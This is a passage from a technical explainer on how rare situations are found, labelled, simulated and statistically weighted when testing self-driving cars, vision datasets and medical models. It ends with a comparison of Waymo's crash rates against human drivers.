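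Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with the objects around the car, their movements and the road layout. The team wrote rules to search these labels for situations such as a cyclist losing control, an emergency vehicle blocking the road, or a car cutting across the lane. They also used Gemini, Google's AI model, to search for certain unusual objects.

In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. The share was small because the rules were meant to discard uneventful driving, which is nearly all driving. People then reviewed the selected miles and kept 30% of them, leaving about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. If the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, watching all the logs nonstop in real time would take 29 years, compared with eleven and a half days for the selected miles.

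Xu and colleagues say the situations in their dataset occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. The trial doesn't show that, because 0.03% is only the share of miles that the search found and the reviewers accepted. If the search missed half of the qualifying miles, the true share is about 0.06%. The figure also combines all types of situation, so any one type is rarer. If a type made up a tenth of the accepted miles, collecting 1,000 miles of it would take about 31 million miles of driving.

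To check that their scenes were unusual, Xu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the rarity of scenes from their dataset and several others. Their scenes scored clearly higher. This is reasonable evidence, but not fully independent, because they had also used Gemini to help find some of the scenes.

Labelling these scenes takes much longer than drawing a box. A labeller watches the whole segment, finds the moment when the car has to react, and picks three paths from those a model has proposed, usually fewer than 12. The labeller then scores each of the three for safety, legality, reaction time, braking and efficiency. If this takes half an hour at $10 an hour, labelling 1,000 scenes costs $5,000. That is more than the software search in the table above, so labelling can become the main expense once a good filter has made searching cheap.

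### Letting a detector choose what to label

Rules work only for situations that somebody has thought of. Jiang and colleagues, whose distinction between rare and hard objects came up earlier, wanted a search that could find unusual objects without a description of them. Their main method measures how unlike other objects each one looks to the detector:

1. They train a detector on a small, fully labelled part of the data.
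2. They run it on the unlabelled recordings. For each object it finds, they save the list of numbers by which the detector represents that object internally.
3. They fit a second model, called a normalizing flow, which estimates how densely objects are packed around any point in this space of numbers.
4. They give each object x the rarity score −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density. An object in a region a thousand times emptier than another's scores 6.9 points higher.
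5. People label the objects with the highest scores, a separate model labels the rest, and the detector trains again on everything.

People label a whole track at a time, meaning one object followed through a scene, because this is cheaper than labelling each frame.

Jiang and colleagues started with labels for 10% of the scenes and let each method choose 1,268 more tracks, about 3% of those remaining. They used vehicles at least 7 metres long as a stand-in for rare vehicles.

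| How the method chose tracks | Share that were large vehicles | Tracks labelled per large vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 38 |
| Disagreement among several detectors | 13.7% | 7.3 |
| Disagreement, without distant or sparse objects | 24.6% | 4.1 |
| Rarity score | 30.6% | 3.3 |
| Rarity score, without distant or sparse objects | 31.9% | 3.1 |

The best search therefore cut the labelling needed for each large vehicle by a factor of 12. Labelling the extra 3% raised the detector's score on large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2, and labelling 6% extra matched that score.

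Jiang and colleagues tried selecting the objects that the detector got wrong, with the true labels available, but this didn't work because it mostly selected objects that were too hard to learn from. Selecting the largest predicted boxes helped with large vehicles but gave lower overall accuracy than the rarity score, probably because objects can be unusual in ways other than size. The rarity score also found flatbed trailers, a motorcycle underneath a trailer, and some objects that people had mislabelled.

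### What a model-driven search misses

The detector has to find an object before anyone can score its rarity. If it misses a person lying in the road, the recording stays among the ordinary ones. Comparing several detectors helps only if at least one of them detects the person.

An object can also be unusual in a way that the detector hasn't learned to represent. If the detector's internal numbers for a wheelchair user are close to those for somebody sitting on a bench, the wheelchair user will look common. Dropping distant and sparsely scanned objects makes sense for training, as Jiang and colleagues argue, but a safety test needs some of them because a car will still encounter them.

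A team can check for these gaps by having people watch a random sample of the recordings that the search rejected. This takes a lot of reviewing because the cases are rare. Suppose Waymo's reviewers watched 10,000 randomly chosen miles from the rejected logs and found nothing unusual. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the rejected miles could still qualify, which is about as many miles as the search found. The reviewers would have watched more miles for this check than for the original selection, and the search could still be missing nearly half of what it should find.

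A cheaper check is to compare the results of two searches. If one search finds 100 unusual scenes, another finds 80, and 60 are the same, then the first search found 60 of the second's 80, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all unusual scenes, there are about 133 in total, and both searches missed about 13. This works only if the two searches miss scenes independently. If both rely on the same detector, they will miss many of the same scenes and the estimate will be too low. It is better to compare the detector's finds with a source that doesn't depend on it, such as records of hard braking or complaints from other road users.

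### Events that nobody can stage

Some rare cases are easy to stage, such as a mattress on a test track or a person in a costume. But staging a real, serious crash would put people's lives at risk, so researchers mostly have to wait for one to happen.

Efforts to collect rare cases can yield very few. *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (Zimmer et al., 2025) describes a dataset from the Technical University of Munich of ten real crashes, recorded by roadside cameras and laser scanners on a German motorway. In some, vehicles overturned or caught fire. The dataset has 48,144 labelled frames and nearly 300,000 boxes drawn on camera images, but for most safety claims the sample size is ten. A system that detected all ten crashes could still miss up to 26% of crashes in general, at 95% confidence.

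Automatic searches for such events also miss some of them. Zimmer and colleagues ran a detector on 128 days of recordings, which showed 831,969 vehicles. The detector reported 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns. But its fixed rules for finding crashes can recognise only rear-end collisions, and the part trained on examples runs only after those rules have raised an alarm, so this search would miss a car that left the road without hitting another vehicle.

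### Paying people to widen coverage

Researchers who need pictures of household objects or ordinary people can pay to have them taken instead of searching for them. The cost then depends less on how rare the case is than on how easily someone can produce it. Four collections show the range of prices.

*ObjectNet*, the test set of household objects in odd positions, was one of the cheapest to collect. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) estimate that each photograph took about 1.5 minutes, and they paid workers $10 an hour on average, so the 95,824 photographs cost about $24,000 in wages. The researchers threw out almost half of them. In 23% of the photographs, workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Cost also limited which objects were included, because the researchers dropped 52 kinds, including golf clubs, as too rare.

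For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people in six regions of the world to photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves and dustbins. One CLIP model recognised 95% of the stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia. The researchers asked for photos of a single, well-lit object with nothing in front of it, so the dataset adds geographic variety but, by design, has few difficult views.

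In the same study, a model trained on 250 images from Dollar Street, another collection of household photographs, did as well on other Dollar Street images as a model trained on 3,000 images from GeoDE. On GeoDE images, a model trained on 4,788 Dollar Street images did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE images. Buying a few images from the target population can therefore be cheaper than buying many from somewhere else.

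Dollar Street has pictures that a web search would never find, because some of the homes have no internet connection. Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) report in *The Dollar Street Dataset* that photographers spent up to a day in each home, often with a local helper. The families earned from $27 to $19,671 a month. They received no payment, so that photographers couldn't use money to get into homes, but families could accept a small gift such as a family portrait.

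The most expensive of the four is Sony's FHIBE, a set of photographs of people for testing whether models work equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Sony released 10,318 of the images, so each released image cost about $74, not counting the part-time work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

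| Collection | Images released | Contributors | Reported money or labour | Cost per released image | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 5,982 workers | 1.5 minutes per photograph at $10 an hour | about $0.48 in wages | Workers photographed objects at home; checkers removed private information |
| GeoDE | 61,940 | Over 4,500 workers | $1.08 per image, without researchers' time | $1.08 | Workers explicitly allowed use in machine learning |
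| Dollar Street | 38,479 | 404 homes in 63 countries | Up to a day of photography per home | No total published | Families signed consent forms |
| FHIBE | 10,318 | 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas | About $758,500 | about $74 | People signed consent forms and can withdraw later |

These prices aren't directly comparable. FHIBE's images show identifiable people and come with detailed outlines of their bodies, whereas GeoDE asked workers to keep people out of their pictures. Xiang and colleagues also point out that when Dollar Street asked families for consent, its stated purpose wasn't AI development.

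Even at $74 an image, FHIBE has few images of most groups. Xiang and colleagues grouped people by each combination of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, which produced 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. If a model makes no mistakes on nine independent images, its error rate could still be as high as 28%. Higher pay for people from hard-to-find groups can also attract people who falsely claim to belong to them, and the team removed some suspicious submissions. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that the project also excluded residents of mainland China and of four American states, including California and Texas, out of legal caution.

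Measuring how hard a dataset's images are costs much less than collecting new ones. Mayo and colleagues say that dataset builders can do this for a few hundred dollars with the viewing-time tools the team released. That is plausible for a sample of the images. Their laboratory participants judged about 200 images an hour, and each image needs 42 judgments, so at $10 an hour an image costs $2.10 and $400 covers about 190 images. *SATBench* (2022), another timed study of how people recognise objects, cost $3,860 in total. The measurement can show that hard images are scarce, but dataset builders still have to find or make more of them.

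### Pooling patients across hospitals

In medicine, doctors do much of the searching for rare cases when they diagnose patients, so the main obstacle is that no single hospital sees enough of these cases. Suppose a disease affects 3 people in 100,000 each year. A hospital serving a million people would see 30 new patients a year and take about 33 years to reach 1,000. If 71 such hospitals combined their records, they would reach 1,000 in under six months.

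*OpenFL* describes the Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, which connected 71 sites to train models that outline glioblastoma, a rare brain tumour. The initiative uses federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the model, so patient data never leave the hospital. This avoids some of the legal and privacy problems of copying records to one place. But it makes rare cases harder to study, because no researcher can compare all the scans side by side and notice an unusual pattern.

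The need for pooling is growing. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a paper on anal cancer, argues that even common cancers are becoming collections of rare ones as doctors classify tumours by their genes. A hospital may have thousands of lung-cancer scans but only a handful for a particular genetic type. Odd vehicles within the category "vehicle" present the same problem.

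Expert labels add to the cost. Biologists checked ImageNet's animals for about 74 cents per photograph, but they only had to name the species. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* calls outlining glioblastomas by hand arduous, because the tumours vary so much. If, for illustration, a specialist took half an hour per scan at $150 an hour, outlining 1,000 scans would cost $75,000, or twice that if two specialists outlined each one. Here, unlike in the driving example, labelling could cost more than finding the cases, because the hospital has already paid for the diagnosis.

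### Who pays and who benefits

Everyone can use a public dataset, including the competitors of whoever paid for it. Sony paid for FHIBE and gives it away. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, paid for Dollar Street's photographs, and MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, pays to host them. These funders had their own reasons, but a company that cares only about its own products would do better to wait for someone else to pay, or to keep its rare cases private. The people who gain most may not be customers, as when a wheelchair user crossing the street benefits from a better detector in somebody else's car.

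Developers judged by average scores have little reason to spend money on rare cases. Correcting one mistake on a common case raises accuracy as much as correcting one on a rare case, and common examples can be found without searching millions of records. A model can even score well by ignoring rare possibilities. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that captions photographs. Unhappy people on beaches are so rare in the data that the program can safely write "happy people on the beach" whenever it detects people and a beach, even if it can't recognise happiness.

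Companies that run cars on public roads have a stronger incentive to collect rare cases, because crashes cost them money. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year, of which 0.03%, or 30,000 miles, involve unusual situations. If one serious injury occurs in every 10,000 of those miles and each costs the company $10 million, the injuries cost it $30 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show why it can be worth searching millions of miles of logs even if the company's average score barely changes. The incentive is weaker when the injured person can't show that the system was at fault, or when someone else, such as a hospital, pays for the mistake.

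Benchmark organisers can also change what they reward. Waymo's dataset consists almost entirely of unusual situations, so good results on ordinary driving can't offset a team's failures in the average score. Ramaswamy and colleagues more broadly urge researchers, who already spend heavily on collecting data, to put more of that money into diverse and representative datasets. Each team still has a reason to leave the expense to others unless its score depends on coverage of rare cases, or a customer or regulator asks for that coverage.

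## Can rare cases be simulated or over-sampled instead?

Because rare cases are so hard to find, engineers can fill a test set with the ones they have or use a simulator to produce more. Both methods make rare cases more common than they are in the target population, so engineers must adjust some of the results for this difference before applying them to real use.

### Enriched test sets

An enriched test set is built to contain a higher share of rare cases than the target population. Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that detects a disease affecting 0.5% of the people screened. A random sample of 2,000 people would include about ten with the disease, which is too few, so the hospital tests the model on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without it.

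Suppose the model flags 900 of the 1,000 diseased people and clears 900 of the 1,000 healthy ones. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased people it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) are both 90%. In this test set, a positive result is also right 90% of the time, because 900 of the 1,000 people flagged have the disease.

Now suppose the hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 have the disease. The model flags 450 of those 500, but it also flags 10% of the 99,500 healthy people, or 9,950. Only 450 of the 10,400 positive results are correct, or about 4%, because there are now far more healthy people for the same model to misclassify.

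The hospital can work this out from the enriched test by weighting each person by their group's real share divided by its share of the test set. The weight is 0.5%/50% = 0.01 for a diseased person and 99.5%/50% = 1.99 for a healthy one. The 900 correct positives then count as 9 and the 100 false ones as 199, so 9/208, or 4.3%, of positive results are correct.

| Measure | On the enriched test set | Weighted to 0.5% disease |
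|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 90% | 4.3% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 90% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Enrichment does not change sensitivity or specificity, because each depends on only one of the two groups. It also does not change the area under the ROC curve, a common score equal to the chance that the model ranks a random diseased person above a random healthy one. Accuracy stays the same here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, it would fall from 87.5% in the enriched test set to 80.1% in the real population.

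Over-sampling a training set causes a similar problem. If half the training cases have the disease, a model may learn to report a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1, for a patient whose real odds are much lower. In the screening programme the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 to 199, which is a probability of 4.3% again. Engineers can make this correction after training if they know how common the disease is.

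Weighting by disease also assumes that the diseased people in the test resemble those who come for screening. Suppose the test cases came from a specialist clinic, where 80% had advanced disease and 20% had early disease. If the model finds 98% of advanced cases and 58% of early ones, that gives the sensitivity of 90%. If only 30% of the cases in screening are advanced, sensitivity drops to 70%. The hospital could weight by stage as well, but only if it recorded the stage of each test case and knows how common each stage is among the cases in screening.

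### Drawing dangerous situations more often

In a simulator, engineers choose how often each situation occurs. With importance sampling, they make dangerous situations common and then weight the results in the same way. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate after n tests is

(1/n) × sum over all tests of f(x) × p(x)/q(x),

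where f(x) is 1 if the car crashed in that test and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one real trip in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on half its trips. Each simulated trip with a cut-in is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car crashes on 10 of 1,000 simulated trips, all of them with cut-ins, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two crashes per million trips. If cut-ins occurred at their real frequency, observing ten such crashes would take about 5 million trips.

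Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) used this method for automated cars in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. They calculated that 1,000 simulated miles would expose a car to challenging situations that take 2 to 20 million real miles to meet. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) applied the method to one car following another and stressed that the altered frequencies bias the result unless the weights compensate.

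The estimate also depends on the 500 trips without a cut-in. Each has a weight of about 2 (0.9999/0.5), so a single crash among them would have raised the estimate from two per million trips to about 2,000 per million. None occurred, but by the rule of three, 500 trips without a crash can't rule out a crash rate of up to 0.6% on ordinary trips. The estimate of two per million is therefore reliable only if the car is safe when nobody cuts in.

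Testing only rare cases assumes that they cause most crashes, which needs its own evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary conditions too, though they make up nearly all driving and so aren't necessarily riskier per mile. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose testing basic skills, such as following another car, separately before estimating the crash rate.

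### When the assumed frequency is wrong

An error in p(x) carries over into the estimated crash rate. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on three trips in 10,000, the true rate is six crashes per million trips, three times the estimate. Running more simulated trips narrows the margin of error around the wrong figure but won't reveal the mistake, because all the trips use the same wrong weight.

Errors in the assumed probabilities of rare events grow when a crash requires several such events in a row, because the simulator multiplies their probabilities. If each of three events is twice as common as the engineers assumed, the whole sequence is eight times as common as in the simulation.

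Liu, Wang and colleagues accept that simulated traffic modelled on recordings of normal driving may not crash at a realistic rate, because the recordings contain so few dangerous moments. They therefore add human error by giving each simulated driver some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They compare the resulting crashes with real crash statistics and adjust the probability of each kind of error, by at most a factor of two per round, until the mix of crash types matches.

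This correction is sensible for the kinds of crashes human drivers have. It doesn't help with situations that people handle easily but an automated car might not, such as a pedestrian in costume, because those rarely cause crashes and so barely appear in crash statistics. Estimates of their frequency have to come from another source, such as the driving logs that companies search for rare cases.

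### The dense-learning experiment

When a road has many vehicles, any of them could do something dangerous at any moment, so it is hard to choose which dangerous situations to make more common. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained a neural network to make this choice. The surrounding vehicles drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network could make one of them do something risky, with a learned probability.

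The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. At first the curse of rarity hindered training, because the many uneventful moments obscured the few that mattered. The researchers therefore deleted the moments with no danger of a crash and joined the rest together. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the steps made no progress.

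On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the car's crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary traffic, each 400 metres long. In the trained traffic it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in about 3,000 tests per million in the trained traffic and 0.16 per million in ordinary traffic, but once the researchers had applied the weights to the trained-traffic results, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed within their precision.

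They also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. The estimates took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that reaching the same precision in ordinary traffic would take 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. From these results, they claimed that the method makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The speed-up is impressive, but it measures how quickly the method reaches the answer that simulating ordinary traffic would eventually give. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because they match that answer on average. If the simulated drivers cut in less often than real ones, both methods will give wrong estimates. The experiment varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, although the researchers say they could add weather and other conditions given enough data.

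### Simulators based on generative models

Simulated traffic can test how a car reacts to other vehicles, but testing whether it recognises an unusual object requires realistic camera and lidar data. Developers now produce such data with generative models, which learn to create new images or video from large collections of examples.

In February, Waymo (2026) described a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Engineers can describe a scene in words, move other road users, or change the route the car took on a recorded drive and see what would have happened. The examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur. Waymo's fleet has driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but the company says Genie's training on a large and varied set of videos lets Waymo explore situations its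 cars have never recorded.

This widens the range of cases considerably, but Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real recordings of such events. For an elephant in the road, there may be no real recordings to compare them with. Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a survey of this field, that more realistic pictures don't necessarily lead to safer driving. A generated scene also doesn't come with a reliable estimate of how often the situation occurs in the real world, so it can show that a car fails in that situation but not how often such failures will happen on the road.

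Other researchers use generated data for training. Many rare events exist only as video from a single forward-facing camera, but driving models expect several views. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that works out from the real video how the car moved, then generates only the missing views, showing what cameras pointing in other directions would have seen.

Researchers gave extra training to a driving model called Alpamayo R1 and tested it on 53 rare events. They ran each event twice in a closed-loop simulator, where the model's own steering and braking determine its next inputs.

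| Extra training data | Driving score (higher is better) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare events from NVIDIA's data, with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same source, with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Rare events from NVIDIA and Waymo, with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views were almost as useful as the real ones. But the randomly chosen recordings had already raised the score to 0.716, so most of the improvement didn't depend on rare events. The test was also small. The collision rates after extra training are multiples of 1/18, which suggests that they come from about 18 cases. No collisions in 18 independent cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 15%, and even 53 cases without a collision would only lower that limit to 5.5%.

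Adding Waymo's public dataset of unusual situations improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu, Chen and colleagues think that score fell because the Waymo data lack such intersections. The NVIDIA data had 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, and the Waymo data had none. For cones or closures that overrode the lane markings, the counts were 671 and 52. Generating side views for more videos doesn't help with events that the videos don't contain.

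### Turning dashcam videos into simulations

Work zones still cause problems for commercial automated vehicles, and each has its own arrangement of cones, barriers and closed lanes. Ordinary drivers film many of them. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, developed a way to turn such videos into simulations:

1. They find Google Street View pictures taken near the same place. A single moving camera can't distinguish a small, close scene from a large, distant one, but the Street View pictures have known positions, which fix the scale.
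2. They reconstruct the camera's path and the shape of the scene from the video and the Street View pictures together.
3. Software detects the vehicles, cones, barrels and other objects in the video, follows them from frame to frame and places them in the three-dimensional scene.
4. They add a road map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, and load everything into an existing driving simulator.
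5. They replay the route that the human driver took and let the simulator score it. None of the drivers in the videos caused an accident, so if the simulated car hits something or leaves the road, the reconstruction or the map is probably wrong.

This produced 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities, and 2,201 of them scored above 90 out of 100 in the replay. The researchers tested several planners on those 2,201 scenes. Planners are programs that choose a car's path once they know where everything is. The best one, which combines a learned model with safety rules, scored 57.5. A purely rule-based planner scored 53.0, and the purely learned ones scored between 17.7 and 32.7. The planners had trained on ordinary driving data, and many failed to change lanes where the cones required it. Removing all moving traffic made little difference to most scores, so the main difficulty was the layout of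 the work zones.

The simulator gave the planners the positions of objects, so they didn't have to recognise any cones. A car on the road would have to recognise objects as well as plan its path. On the other hand, a planner might do better with some training on work zones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the weakest planner on their scenes, its score rose as they added more cities.

The replay check has a drawback similar to that of ImageNet's vote. The simulator gives high scores to smooth, uneventful driving and lower scores to hard braking, near misses and crossing into a closed or oncoming lane, even when a worker has waved the driver through. Ghosh and colleagues relaxed the lane rule for the check, but they acknowledge that near misses, the events they most want to keep, still score poorly. Some of the 2,043 rejected scenes are therefore probably accurate and unusually difficult.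 The source videos also show only daytime driving in good weather, so the method can't supply a work zone at night in the rain.

### Synthetic images of rare tumours

It is unclear whether a model can generate convincing medical images of a rare disease after seeing few examples. Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow*, trained an image generator on microscope slides of seven types of pancreatic tumour from 544 operations. They mainly wanted pictures for teaching pathologists, but suggest that such images could also help train diagnostic models.

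Two pathologists rated the generated images from 0 (doesn't look real) to 3 (represents the tumour type well). Among the six types with known incidence, the more common ones tended to get higher ratings. One pathologist, who had no part in developing the generator, gave an average of 2.9 to the most common type in the training data, with 192 operations, and 1.2 to a type with only 20. But another type with 20 operations got 2.4, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain the ratings. Some tumours are harder to generate because a pathologist needs to see two features in the same image. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only six types, with ten images of each type per generator setting.

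The settings had a clearer effect. When the researchers moved each image halfway towards the average for its tumour type in the generator's internal representation, the images became better examples of the typical tumour, and the independent pathologist's mean rating rose from 1.51 to 2.31. But they covered less of the variety that doctors see. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.460 to 0.104.

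The same pathologist gave real images from the training set a mean of only 1.63. Those images often show a part of the tumour without its distinctive features, so a high rating doesn't mean that a synthetic image is more realistic than a real one. Selecting synthetic images by expert rating may exclude atypical cases, much as ImageNet lost images that annotators found hard to recognise. That may be acceptable in a textbook, but a diagnostic model also has to handle atypical tumours. Xu, Nasir and colleagues didn't test whether their images improve diagnosis.

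### Cases missing from both data and imagination

A simulator can turn one recorded work zone into thousands of variations, and its makers can add unusual cases they think of, such as an elephant on the road, but it can't include a kind of case that is neither in its data nor imagined by its makers. Importance sampling has the same limit. The weighted estimate is correct only if q(x), the probability that the simulator draws situation x, is above zero for every situation in which a crash could really happen. If the simulator never draws a situation, the estimate leaves out the crashes that situation would cause.

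In the earlier log of 500 objects in the road, the chance that the next object would be of a new kind was about 2.8%. A simulator built from that log would produce only the 37 kinds in the log, even after a billion simulated miles. Only more real driving or someone else's data can show what the missing kinds look like. Waymo's use of general video draws on other people's data and should help, although people seldom film the most sudden and dangerous events.

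The best reply to this is that many failures don't require a new kind of hazard. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a traffic simulator in which the makers specify each hazard, including what triggers it, what the road user then does and how likely it is. In one run, a vehicle cut in front of a car controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. The car stopped, and after the other vehicle had gone, it pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. The makers had programmed the cut-in and the inattentive driver separately but hadn't planned the sequence, which exposed a weakness in how the car restarts.

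Fifty familiar elements make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, far more than a person would think to write down, so a simulator that combines them freely can produce cases its makers didn't anticipate. There is also reason to expect models to fail on such combinations. Abbas and Deny found that image-recognition networks did much worse on objects that were both rotated and resized than on objects with only one of these changes.

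Recombination is good at finding faults in how a car reacts to familiar things, but it helps less with unfamiliar objects, especially when the simulator skips perception. Sun and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes about 2,000 times as often per mile as a human driver, but in those tests they gave the software the true positions of everything around the car. The estimate therefore leaves out crashes caused by a failure to recognise something.

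A developer could measure what share of surprises recombination covers by freezing the simulator, continuing to drive on real roads, and checking whether the simulator could have produced each new surprise. If it could have produced 34 of the next 40, it would be missing about 15% of surprises, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 30%.

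## What has driving on public roads shown about rare situations?

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough without a human at the wheel for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers, and Waymo's rate is much lower. Yet within a year the company issued several recalls because its cars kept mishandling certain uncommon situations, such as a school bus stopping to pick up children.

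### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles were in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million), and the rest were in Austin and Atlanta. The cars were in 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo's percentages and totals work out to 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

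Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. A true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 could plausibly produce that count, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report and lists the others as "unknown". The totals for less severe crashes are more reliable. The cars were in about 183 crashes in which anyone was injured, compared with an expected 1,024, and 80 in which an airbag inflated, compared with an expected 437. Both are reductions of 82%.

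Waymo calculates the expected numbers as follows:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from public records for the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways and keeping only passenger vehicles.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because each driver was in a crash. Counting it once would nearly halve the human rate, since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.
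3. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.
4. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure to allow for the 32% that police never hear about, an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

The third step uses the same kind of weighting that corrects an enriched test set, but it weights districts instead of diseased and healthy patients. It leaves some differences uncorrected. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage records are annual averages. Without the fourth step, Waymo would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes, and the serious-injury comparison doesn't use that step.

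The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, has also compared Waymo with human drivers. The comparison is difficult mainly because the two groups report different incidents. Until 2025, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact involving an automated car, even a scraped underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Waymo's method adds an estimate of the missing human crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead removed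 trivial incidents from the automated cars' record. They read the company reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name.

The researchers began with 977 incidents from all companies and discarded about a quarter, mostly because the car wasn't on a public road, a human was driving, or the incident didn't amount to a crash. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06 per million miles, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

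| | Waymo's comparison | The institute's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Roads | Surface streets | Surface streets |
| Human comparison | Weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Whole urban areas |
| Unreported human injury crashes | Added by estimate | Left out |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
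| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

The reductions in injury crashes are almost identical even though the rates behind them differ by a factor of about 2.5, because Teoh and colleagues applied a stricter standard to both Waymo and human drivers. The two comparisons agree less well for San Francisco alone, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the institute's rates work out to 76% fewer. Waymo's rate for human drivers there is more than five times the institute's. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and location probably explains much of the rest, because an urban area includes quiet suburbs where Waymo's cars seldom went.

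Austin was the only city where Waymo did no better than human drivers. Its crash rate there was 3% higher than theirs in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo had only two crashes in just over half a million miles, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high, so the result is not evidence of a problem in Austin. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

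The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Judging which incidents a reasonable person would report is subjective, though they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Almost half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured. The results apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. The institute's analysis is independent, but it relies on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

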